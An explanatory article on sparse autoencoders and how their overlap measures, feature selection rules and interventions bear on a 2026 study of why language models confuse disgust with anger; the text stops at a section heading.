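# Feature overlap and co-activation in sparse autoencoders: why related concepts such as anger and disgust are confused

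## How sparse autoencoders read concepts out of a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret, called *features*. Each feature is active on only a minority of inputs. For example, one may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to mistakes in computer code. Together the features make up a *dictionary*, which researchers often read as a list of the model's concepts, or as a map on which related concepts lie close together. A concept here is any category that people name, such as anger, the past tense or December.

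Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not always separate related concepts into different features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) traced the emotion judgements of seven language models to small sets of features. The sets for anger and disgust share members and tend to be active on the same texts, and the models often mistake disgust for anger. The natural explanation is that the models do not fully separate the two concepts and that this causes the mistakes, but the same pattern could also come from the SAE, the emotions themselves, or the labels on the texts. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what an SAE does and what exactly overlaps.

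### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, the model represents each token by a list of numbers called its *activation*. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The SAEs in the emotion study work on the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

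Most work on SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of arrows for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The more strongly a concept is present, the longer its arrow.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks, including one in which five concepts share two dimensions, their directions pointing from the centre of a pentagon to its corners. Because such directions are not exactly at right angles, an active concept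 leaves a faint signal, called *interference*, along its neighbours' directions. Interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix too varied to be one concept. If the real units are directions that run across many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions, and they use SAEs to do this.

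### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x, with its n numbers, into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature. The decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. The entry fᵢ is the activation strength of feature i, and column i of D, written dᵢ, is that feature's direction. The decoder's equation expands to x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. As in the "Canada" picture, this is a sum of a few arrows, each with its own length.

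The number of features is the dictionary's *width*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. The dictionaries in the emotion study are narrower, with about 16,000 features for most models and 32,000 for one.

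Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty S, whose weight λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, an SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and individual features would not need to be interpretable.

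The most direct penalty counts the active features, and the average count over many tokens is the dictionary's *L0*. All three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had an L0 below 300, so on average only a tiny fraction of the features were active on each token, even when 34 million were available. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's public dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, which have target L0 values between 10 and 150.

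How an SAE reaches a low L0 depends mostly on σ. Suppose that, for some token, the encoder's weighted sums for four features are 2.0, 0.3, −0.5 and 1.1. Early SAEs used *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves 2.0, 0.3, 0 and 1.1. Three features are active, one of them barely. To reduce the number of active features, these SAEs added an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, because a plain count has no useful gradient for ordinary training methods. Gao and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty pushes every strength towards zero, including those that should be high. Their own SAEs use *TopK*, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. With k = 2, the result is 2.0, 0, 0 and 1.1.

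*JumpReLU* gives each feature a learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero. With thresholds of 0.5, it also yields 2.0, 0, 0 and 1.1. On another token, with sums of 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1, JumpReLU would keep all four features, while TopK would still keep two. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, designed their SAEs around JumpReLU because a feature's weighted sum is often slightly positive when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets this false alarm through. Lowering the offset b would remove the false alarm, but it would also lower the feature's strength wherever the concept is present. A threshold removes the false alarm without this loss of strength. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, and Shu and colleagues used these dictionaries. The choice matters for any study of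 overlap because faint false alarms in one feature while a related one is active would count as the two firing together.

### Why each feature should stand for one concept

To recover concepts from a superposition, the encoder has to work out thousands of strengths from a much shorter list of numbers, and in general infinitely many answers fit. Sparsity narrows them down. In the pentagon, suppose that the activation is an arrow of length 1 to one of the corners. A dictionary of the five corner directions can rebuild this arrow from a single feature at strength 1, or from the two neighbouring corners, each at a strength of about 1.62. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the answer with one feature has the lower penalty and is also the correct one.

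An SAE is meant to undo superposition in this way. Its dictionary has more directions than the model has dimensions, so concepts don't need to share directions, and the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from explaining one concept using its neighbours. Bricken and colleagues expected sparsity to prevent superposition within the dictionary too, since it might otherwise recur at every level.

An SAE that worked as intended would learn a separate feature for each concept, even if the model stored two concepts in similar directions. The two features would also have similar directions, because the SAE would copy the model's geometry, but neither would fire merely because the other concept was present. Superposition in the language model therefore doesn't fully explain why one feature fires for both anger and disgust.

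A low loss does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the model's real structure. Gao and colleagues note a limiting case: an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding a direction for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and treat the recovery of real structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity. One experiment in their review used artificial data generated from 128 known directions, called *true features*. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

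Nobody has such an answer key for a real language model. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to contain. Many papers use "feature" for both. Whichever word is used, the unit is a product of training, and its match with a concept is a hypothesis. Even a good match may not be one-to-one, since one concept can spread over several narrower units (*feature splitting*), usually as the SAE's width grows.

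### Four measures of overlap

Researchers use "overlap" for at least four different quantities. The plainest is the number of features that two concepts share. One first selects a set of features for each concept, A for anger and B for disgust, and then computes the *Jaccard index*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A has 10 features, B has 14 and they share 4, the two sets contain 20 different features and J is 4/20, or 0.2. The index runs from 0 to 1, but its values are lower than one might expect. Two sets of equal size that share half their members have an index of only 0.33, and a set of 5 inside a set of 50 has an index of 0.1. The index also depends on the rule researchers used to select the sets.

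*Co-activation* is the tendency of features, or of sets of features, to be active on the same inputs. Where strength matters, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For strengths a and b on a series of texts, with averages ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

If one feature has strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four texts, and another has strengths 1, 1, 3 and 3 on the same texts, their correlation is r = 4/√20, or about 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. When it matters only whether a feature fires, one can compare how often two features fire together with the rate expected by chance, p(i)p(j), where p(i) and p(j) are the rates at which each feature fires. If feature i fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens and feature j fires on 50, we would expect 5 joint firings by chance, so 20 would be four times the chance rate.

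Shu and colleagues apply the Pearson correlation to whole sets by averaging the strengths of each set's features on each text and then correlating the averages. This measure is not independent of the Jaccard index, because a feature that belongs to both sets enters both averages and so raises the correlation by itself. For the sets of 10 and 14 features with 4 in common, the correlation would be about 0.34 even if all 20 features varied equally and independently of one another.

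A third quantity is the similarity of two features' directions. The *cosine* of the angle between them is

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine equals 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6. In high dimensions even small values can be informative, because two random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02. Templeton and colleagues used the cosine to find a feature's neighbours, and most descriptions of dictionaries as maps rely on it. Researchers normally use it to compare the decoder's directions, which determine what each feature adds to the activation. What makes a feature fire depends instead on the encoder's weights.

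None of these three quantities shows what a feature does to the model's answer. For that, researchers have to intervene. *Ablation* sets a feature's activation to zero and records the change in the output, often in the *logit*, the score that the model assigns to a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. The effect of feature i on the answer "anger" is

Δ(i, anger) = logit(anger) − logit(anger, with fᵢ = 0)

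and likewise for "disgust". If ablating one feature lowers the score for "anger" by 0.6 and the score for "disgust" by 0.4, the two concepts share an effect. *Activation patching* copies feature activations from one input into the model's run on another, for example from a frightening text into a joyful one, to see whether the answer follows. *Steering* raises or lowers a feature's activation to change the output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

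Such edits need some care, because x̂ is never a perfect copy of x. Anyone who puts the edited reconstruction in place of the activation also deletes whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited list of strengths. To ablate a feature with strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), one subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the activation and leaves everything else as it was. A second difficulty has no such neat solution. If the model has several routes to the same answer, ablating a feature that it really uses may change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues nonetheless rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect above co-activation, which on its own they class as weak evidence about mechanism.

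The four measures can disagree. Suppose a feature for "Monday" has direction (1, 0) and one for "Tuesday" has direction (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so they would be close together on a map of the dictionary. But a token names one day or the other, so the features fire on different tokens. If "Monday" has strengths 2, 0, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and "Tuesday" has 0, 3, 0 and 0, their correlation is −0.33. The opposite can happen in the "Canada" example, where the features for "country" and "North America" might have directions at right angles and still fire together whenever the name appears. A report that two concepts "overlap" is therefore hard to assess unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

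### Where overlap could come from

However it is measured, an overlap has four main possible sources. The language model may itself store related concepts along nearby directions, because it has more concepts than dimensions. The SAE may have introduced the overlap, or hidden part of it, through errors such as *hedging* and *absorption*. In hedging, the SAE mixes correlated true features into one because it has too few features, or too few active ones, to represent each. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires in its place. The concepts may also really overlap, as when someone who finds a stranger's rubbish on the doorstep is angry and disgusted at once. Finally, the labels may be ambiguous. If a data set allows only one emotion per text, such a case gets a single label, and researchers looking for disgust features will find them partly in texts labelled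 as angry.

Shu and colleagues accept that some of the overlap they found may be genuine emotional overlap, since a text labeled "disgust" may also contain secondary anger. They think the models' consistent bias toward anger suggests that the models also contribute to the overlap, but their experiments cannot fully separate what the models learned from ambiguity in the labels.

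## Anger and disgust in seven language models: which features they share

Shu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. They used published SAEs that other groups had trained for every layer. The texts were 9,870 short accounts of emotional experiences from four collections. Each writer had labeled the emotion they felt as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise.

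Writers in EXPRESS, one of the collections, could report several emotions at once. Shu and colleagues kept only texts of at most 50 words with a single emotion, and used GPT-4o to remove those whose label fitted one passage better than the whole text. This filtering probably lowers the measured overlap a little, since it excludes accounts whose writers reported more than one emotion.

The prompt presents the text and ends with "the emotion implied is:", so the model's next token is its answer. Shu and colleagues compare the model's logits for the six emotion words rather than letting it write freely. They read the feature activations at the final token, because by then the model has processed the whole text and is about to answer. An "anger feature" in this study is therefore one that matters when the model is about to name an emotion, and it does not have to fire on the angry words in the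 text.

### Selecting the features for each emotion

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with its own dictionary of about 16,000 features, so there are more than 400,000 candidates. Shu and colleagues first filter them by activation. For each emotion, they average every feature's strength over the texts with that label and keep the most active features. In the first version of their paper, *From Syntax to Emotion*, they kept the top 5%.

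A feature can be very active without affecting the answer, so in the second step they ablate each remaining feature and record how much the emotion's logit changes.

Many features that pass both tests have no special connection with any one emotion. The first version lists some of them for Gemma-2-2B. A feature described as responding to colons counts as important for five of the six emotions, and one for programming terms counts as important for all six. The colon feature appears because every prompt ends in a colon. Ablating it may well disturb the answer, but that isn't evidence about anger.

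The current version deals with such features through a score based on *entropy*, which measures how evenly something is spread over several options. Let pₑ be the share of a feature's influence that falls on emotion e. Then the entropy is

H = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ

and the usual way to turn it into a weight, with six emotions, is

w = 1 − H / ln 6

The weight is 1 for a feature tied to a single emotion and 0 for one spread evenly over all six. A feature split evenly between two emotions has a weight of 0.61, with 0.39 for three, 0.23 for four and 0.10 for five. The colon feature would therefore rank very low under this weighting, while a feature tied only to anger and disgust could still rank high.

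Shu and colleagues then split the scored features into strong and weak groups, and reduce the strong group to the smallest set that still effectively drives the model's answer. In Gemma-2-2B, this leaves 13 features for anger and 38 for disgust.

### How many features the two emotions share

Averaged over the seven models, the Jaccard index for anger and disgust is 0.12. It is 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.065 in the two Gemma-3-12B models. For joy and surprise, another pair of emotions whose features tend to fire together, the average is 0.05.

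The index of 0.19 for Gemma-2-2B is a larger overlap than it looks, because two sets of such different sizes cannot come near an index of 1. If all 13 anger features were also disgust features, the index would be 13/38, or 0.34, so the observed value is more than half of the maximum.

One can also work backwards from the index to the number of shared features. (This arithmetic, and the estimates built on it below, are not Shu and colleagues' own.) If the sets have a and b members and the index is J, the number they share is

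s = J(a + b) / (1 + J)

For Gemma-2-2B this gives 0.19 × 51 / 1.19, or about 8 shared features, which make up 62% of the anger set but only 21% of the disgust set. The Jaccard index does not show this asymmetry because it treats the two sets alike.

The estimate assumes that Shu and colleagues computed one index over each whole set. If they instead computed an index within each layer and averaged the results, the number of shared features could be quite different.

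Chance is unlikely to explain the eight features that anger and disgust share. Two sets of 13 and 38 features, drawn at random from the most active 5% of a single layer's dictionary, would share 0.6 features on average, and fewer if the draws came from many layers. The other emotions in Gemma-2-2B also overlap less. The six emotions' sets have 140 members in total but only 121 different features, so 19 of the memberships are repeats. Anger and disgust account for at least 8 of these, which leaves at most 11 for all other combinations of emotions.

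The eight features may represent fewer than eight concepts. The residual stream carries forward what each layer adds to it, so nearly the same concept can appear in the dictionaries of several layers. A single shared concept that persisted through four layers would count as four shared features. In the first version, three fear features from layers 21, 22 and 23 have nearly identical descriptions, all concerning fear and anxiety. McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they tried to build a multi-layer model by joining single-layer SAEs, and they had to devise a procedure for skipping the duplicates.

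### How the selection rule changes the overlap

Shu and colleagues measured the overlap after applying the entropy score, which favours features that belong to few emotions. This probably lowered the overlap they found, and the two versions of the paper give some idea of how much.

The first version selected features by activation and ablation, without the entropy score. In Gemma-2-2B, it found 77 features in the later layers, where features for emotions appear. The sets for the six emotions had 161 members in total, so each feature belonged to 2.1 emotions on average. The averages for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were between 2.1 and 2.2. In the current version, the sets for Gemma-2-2B have 140 members drawn from 121 features, an average of about 1.2 emotions per feature. The entropy score should lower this average, but the two versions differ in other ways, so it may not account for the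 whole drop.

The Jaccard index is sensitive to this choice. Suppose that 20 general features, relevant to every emotion, had remained in both the anger and the disgust set of Gemma-2-2B. The sets would then share 28 of their 63 distinct features, and the index would be 0.44 instead of 0.19.

The better number depends on the question. A feature that raises the scores of all six emotions equally cannot change a model's answer from disgust to anger, so it makes sense to leave it out when studying why models confuse the two. But 0.19 is too low as a measure of how much a model's handling of anger has in common with its handling of disgust, because the method discards most of the features they share.

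Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, used a different rule to select features and found that no two emotions shared any of their top six. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a text-to-speech system, then had the system speak the same sentences in the same voice, once neutrally and once with an emotion such as happiness, sadness or anger. They scored each feature by the proportion of emotional recordings in which it fired minus the proportion of neutral recordings in which it fired.

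This rule does not penalise features for being shared between emotions. A feature for emotional speech in general would have scored highly for every emotion, so its absence from the top six is informative. But comparing only six features can miss overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the six strongest disgust features could all be among the 30 or so not shared with anger, and the top six would then show no overlap either. The emotions that Du and colleagues compared are also less alike than anger and disgust.

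### Why the two sets fire together

Shu and colleagues report that the average strengths of the two feature sets have a correlation of 0.48 for anger and disgust and 0.30 for joy and surprise. Part of each correlation comes from features the two sets share, so these figures are not independent evidence that the emotions are entangled.

How large is this part? Suppose that all the features vary equally and independently of one another. Then the correlation between the two averages is

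r = s / √(ab)

In Gemma-2-2B, the eight shared features alone imply a correlation of 8 / √(13 × 38), or about 0.36. Across the seven models, the sets average 39.7 features for anger and 71.5 for disgust. With an index of 0.12, sets of these sizes share about 12 features, which implies a correlation of 0.22, a little under half of the observed 0.48. For joy and surprise, an index of 0.05 implies a correlation of about 0.10 if the two sets are of similar size, compared with the observed 0.30.

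If the assumption of equal and independent features is roughly right, both pairs therefore fire together more than their shared features would explain. But very weak correlations between features could produce the difference, because averaging over dozens of features cancels out their independent fluctuations and preserves what they have in common. If each feature had a correlation of 0.01 with every other feature, in its own set and in the other, the expected figure for anger and disgust would rise from 0.22 to 0.49.

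A background correlation of 0.01 could have many causes. For example, more emotional accounts might slightly raise every emotion feature at once. The remaining co-activation is therefore weak evidence for a specific link between anger and disgust. The evidence would be stronger if the co-activation persisted after removing the shared features from both averages, and if it clearly exceeded that of an unlikely pair such as anger and joy.

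The correlation can also be misleading because features differ in strength. A single strong shared feature can make two largely separate sets seem to vary together. If two sets of 10 features share only one, and that feature has a variance of 25 while all the others have a variance of 1, the Jaccard index is 1/19, or 0.05, but the correlation is 25/34, or 0.74.

### Smaller overlap in the Gemma 3 models

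The index falls from 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.065 in the Gemma-3-12B models. Because the SAEs changed along with the models, this drop doesn't necessarily mean that larger and newer models represent anger and disgust more distinctly.

McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 dictionaries with several methods that may reduce feature sharing regardless of the model. One is *Matryoshka* training, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activation, so the first features have to be useful without the later ones. They say in the release announcement that this fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope, which supplied the Gemma 2 dictionaries. They also added a penalty on features that fire very often, which is more likely to affect a feature that responds to every unpleasant experience than one that responds to spoiled food.

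The SAEs also differ in sparsity. The new SAEs for every layer have a target L0 of 10 or 100, and training pushes the number of active features towards that target whether it is too high or too low. An SAE with only about 10 active features per token has to divide up an emotional text differently from one with 100.

The lower overlap in the larger model may still reflect a real difference between the models, not just between their SAEs. A 12-billion-parameter model presumably has more concepts than a 2-billion-parameter one, yet the SAE width stayed at about 16,000. If a narrow dictionary merges related concepts, as hedging predicts, the larger model should have shown more overlap. A comparison across two generations of SAEs cannot settle this, but training both kinds of SAE on the same model would separate the two explanations.

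The agreement between the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B is weaker evidence than it might seem. McDougall and colleagues made the chat models' SAEs by fine-tuning the base models' SAEs on conversations, so any peculiarity of a base model's SAE could well persist in its chat version.

### Few strong features for anger, many weak ones for disgust

The feature sets for anger and disgust also differ in size and in the effect of ablating a single feature. The table gives the averages of both measures over the seven models, with fear for comparison. The last column is the product of the two averages.

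| Emotion | Features in the set | Effect per feature | Features × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.563 | 22.4 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.277 | 19.8 |
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.040 | 34.9 |

Lowering the logit for "anger" by 0.563 multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected answer by 0.57. Removing the average disgust feature has a much smaller effect, multiplying the odds of "disgust" by 0.76, while removing the average fear feature cuts the odds of "fear" to about a third. Disgust thus depends on many features with small individual effects, whereas fear depends on a few with large effects.

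The products for anger and disgust are fairly close, which suggests that the two emotions have similar total support, distributed differently across features. The comparison is rough, because the effects of separate ablations need not add up and the averages cover very different models. The method also links the two columns, since a search for the smallest effective set needs more features when each one is weak. The disgust set is therefore large partly because its features are weak.

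The number of features alone is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents an emotion. In Gemma-2-2B, the first version of the study found 19 features for disgust and 31 for anger. The new selection rule, applied to the same model and the same published SAEs, gives 38 for disgust and 13 for anger. Individual disgust features are weak under both methods. The first version found only two that were specific to disgust and changed a logit by more than 0.4.

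Disgust may be spread out because it covers more than one kind of experience. When Shu and colleagues grouped the disgust features of Gemma-2-2B into two clusters, one responded most strongly to physical contamination, such as a spoiled pistachio, a spoiled brownie or someone eating live worms. The other responded to people's behaviour, including a soldier's cruelty, a drunk man's insults and a father's refusal to take responsibility for his family's suffering.

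Many people would call the second group of events infuriating as well as disgusting. If the features shared with anger belong mainly to this cluster, much of the overlap could correctly reflect the fact that some events provoke both emotions. That explanation would be much less convincing if the features belong equally to the cluster for spoiled food, so it would be useful to count the shared features in each cluster.

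Joy also divides into two clusters in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shu and colleagues describe one as the joy of experiences and company and the other as the joy of achievement and reward, but the examples do not fit this description especially well. In Gemma-2-2B, the first cluster includes winning a race and a video game, while in Llama the second includes watching one's team win. The clusters are distinct to some degree, but their names are an interpretation. The disgust clusters call for the same caution, since the social one contains two cases of people spitting in public.

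### Is there a disgust feature?

In the first version of the paper, Shu and colleagues concluded that the model predicts disgust by combining related concepts. This is a stronger conclusion than the current overlap figures would suggest. Judging by the descriptions published with the SAEs, they found no feature explicitly about disgust among those that mattered for the answer. The features they did find had descriptions such as "references to power dynamics and social interactions".

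Feature descriptions are short summaries, often written by a language model from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, and they can miss what a feature does when a model is about to name an emotion. The clusters in the current version give a different impression. Texts about spoiled food and live worms are very clear examples of disgust, so the dictionary may well have features for physical disgust whose descriptions don't mention it. Confirming this would require checking that these features don't fire on texts about other emotions.

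A search that started from the vocabulary also had trouble with disgust. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) looked for features that promote the names of 27 emotions in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, eight times as many as the Gemma dictionaries in the emotion study and four times as many as the Llama ones.

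Their search had three stages. First they took each feature's direction d and computed its dot product with the output vector u of every token v in the model's vocabulary:

score(v) = d · uᵥ

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the feature most directly promotes in the model's output. A language model then rated how well the top 25 tokens matched the emotion. Finally, Presa and Oliveira used the best candidate features to steer the model being studied as it wrote a scene, and five other language models judged which emotion the scene expressed.

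Anger features were easy to find. In Llama, one feature promotes words such as "wrath" and "glare", and steering with it produced a scene that the judges classed as angry in all five runs. Gemma's anger feature succeeded in both of its runs. For disgust, the best candidate in Llama passed only 6 of 10 yes-or-no judgements, and Presa and Oliveira list it as partial. The best candidate in Gemma passed 1 of 12. A wider dictionary did not by itself yield a clean feature for disgust.

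They did eventually produce disgust in both models by steering a different kind of feature, which normally affects how the model speaks about itself. In Llama, the feature that worked normally strengthens the persona of a helpful AI assistant. The judges of this result had to choose from 15 emotions that did not include anger, and in the test of the anger features they had to choose from 12 that did not include disgust. They never had to choose between the two, so they could have labelled an angry scene as disgusted or a disgusted scene as angry. The catalogue shows that disgust is harder to produce than anger with a single feature, but it does not show that the features it found distinguish the two emotions.

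Presa and Oliveira had similar trouble with other neighbouring emotions. Their first candidate for boredom in Llama produced scenes that the judges mostly classed as sad, and a candidate for sadness in Gemma produced boredom at two of the three strengths they tried. They found a clean feature for joy in Gemma, but in Llama they at first obtained joy only by combining a feature for excitement with one for a reverent, grateful voice, which together produced joy in 15 of 15 judgements. A model can therefore express an emotion perfectly well even if it has no single feature for that emotion.

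The choice of layer may matter more than the number of features in the dictionary. Presa and Oliveira examined one layer in each model, about halfway through. In the first version of their paper, Shu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the features of each layer in turn. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe reliably distinguished fear and sadness from anger after layer 13, but disgust from anger only after layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through. Its accuracy over the six emotions exceeded 90% in the late layers, so the dictionaries as a whole contain enough information to separate anger from disgust, even though the selected sets overlap. If the distinction emerges equally late in Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer would have been too early to find a clean disgust feature.

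## Anger and disgust: whether shared features cause the mistakes

In the seven models, anger and disgust share features, and the models often output "anger" for texts labelled as disgust. The sharing alone does not explain these mistakes, because a feature that supports both answers equally gives neither an advantage. Shared features can cause the mistakes only if they affect the choice between the two words.

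### How a shared feature can tip the answer

The model's answer is the emotion word with the highest logit. Between anger and disgust, only the difference between the two logits matters:

g = logit(anger) − logit(disgust)

The odds of "anger" against "disgust" are e to the power g, so the model gives "anger" the higher probability when g is above zero. If the effects of separate features roughly add up, feature i contributes Δ(i, anger) − Δ(i, disgust) to the difference g.

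Suppose a model reads about a dinner guest who wipes his nose on the tablecloth. A shared feature for offensive behaviour adds 2.0 to the score for "anger" and 1.6 to the score for "disgust". A second feature, specific to disgust, adds 0.3 to "disgust" alone. If nothing else contributes, "anger" has the higher score, 2.0 compared with 1.9. The probabilities across the six emotion words are then about 41% for anger, 37% for disgust and 5.5% for each of the other four.

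The shared feature contributed most to narrowing down the answer, since it ruled out joy, fear, sadness and surprise. It also caused the mistake, because it adds 0.4 more to the score for "anger" than to the score for "disgust", and the disgust feature is too weak to make up the difference. If the shared feature had added 1.8 to both scores, "disgust" would have scored 0.3 higher than "anger". A disgust feature of strength 0.5 would also have produced the right answer, even with the shared feature unchanged.

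The same error can be described by saying that the shared feature promotes "anger" more than "disgust", or that the specific feature is too weak. The model may also start with a bias towards the word "anger" that is unrelated to any feature in either set.

The gap in strength between anger and disgust features is wider in Gemma-2-2B than in the averages over the seven models. Shu and colleagues found that ablating a disgust feature in Gemma-2-2B changes the "disgust" logit by 0.155 on average, while ablating an anger feature changes the "anger" logit by 0.564. It would take nearly four average disgust features to offset one average anger feature. But each average covers only one emotion's logit. To find out whether sharing is harmful, we need to measure how each shared feature affects the difference between the two logits.

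### Removing the features and copying them

Shu and colleagues ablated each emotion's selected features layer by layer and counted how often the model's answer changed to a different emotion. This happened in under 20% of cases in early layers and about 80% in late layers, so the models depend on these features when they answer. But the sets contain both shared and specific features, so the experiment can't show which kind caused a change from "disgust" to another answer.

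Activation patching gives more direct evidence. When Shu and colleagues patched disgust features into the model's run on another text, the model often output "anger".

This result is the study's best evidence that the overlap causes mistakes. If the earlier estimate for Gemma-2-2B is right, 8 of its 13 anger features also belong to the disgust set, so copying the disgust set also copies most of the anger set. But an account of a soldier's cruelty may well express anger, and features copied from it would then carry that anger over correctly. The evidence would be much stronger if disgust features copied from accounts of spoiled food also produced "anger".

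Shu and colleagues also tested whether the selected features in neighbouring layers form a chain. They ablated the features in one layer, which weakened those in the next and lowered the emotion's logit. They then restored the next layer's features to their original strengths and measured how much of the lost logit came back. Depending on the model, this recovered between 73% and 105% of the loss for fear, but only 51% to 75% for disgust. Disgust had the lowest recovery of the six emotions in every model except the base version of Gemma 3 4B, where surprise was slightly lower.

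Between a quarter and a half of the disgust signal therefore reaches the answer without passing through the selected features of the next layer. This is consistent with disgust being spread thinly over many features. It also means that the selected features capture disgust less completely than fear, and that any overlap figure based on them leaves out part of what the model uses.

### Strengthening the disgust features

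If disgust features are too weak, amplifying them should help. Shu and colleagues measured the results by *F1*, which combines precision P (the share of "disgust" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of disgust texts that the model labels correctly):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that correctly labels 40 of 100 disgust texts, and wrongly labels 20 other texts as disgust, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.50.

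The table shows some of the results at the highest amplification. The last column gives the F1 for the emotions that were not the target.

| Model and layer | Amplified emotion | F1 for that emotion | F1 for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | Disgust | 0.29 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 34 | Disgust | 0.44 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | Disgust | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
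| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | Disgust | 0.49 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Surprise | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 37 | Surprise | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.32 |

In the first three rows, disgust improves from about 0.4 to over 0.6, and the other emotions improve slightly. This second improvement suggests that the amplified features are less active on angry texts than on disgusted ones. If they were equally active on both, the model would have started to label angry texts as disgust, and the scores for the other emotions should have fallen.

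Surprise behaves this way. Amplifying its features sharply lowers the scores for the other emotions, probably because the model then labels all kinds of texts "surprise". In the first version of their paper, Shu and colleagues noticed that surprise features are often active on texts about other emotions, especially joy.

The gains for disgust are also hard to explain if the shared features raise "anger" much more than "disgust", because amplifying such features would widen the gap. In the tablecloth example, multiplying both features by eight would raise "anger" to 16.0 and "disgust" to only 15.2, so the wrong answer's lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.8. Since amplification helped in most of the layers reported, the disgust features in those layers must on balance raise "disgust" more than "anger", whether or not some of them are shared.

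Layer 30 of Llama is the exception, and it may be a case of harmful sharing. An F1 of 0.29 can result from too many "disgust" answers or too few. If the model had found every disgust text, this score would imply about five wrong "disgust" answers for each right one, and scores for the other emotions would have fallen sharply. They fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, so the model probably missed most of the disgust texts, as expected if the amplified features pushed it towards another answer. An obvious check is whether that answer was "anger". Alternatively, such a strong edit may simply have taken the activations outside their normal range.

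### Learning how much to scale each feature

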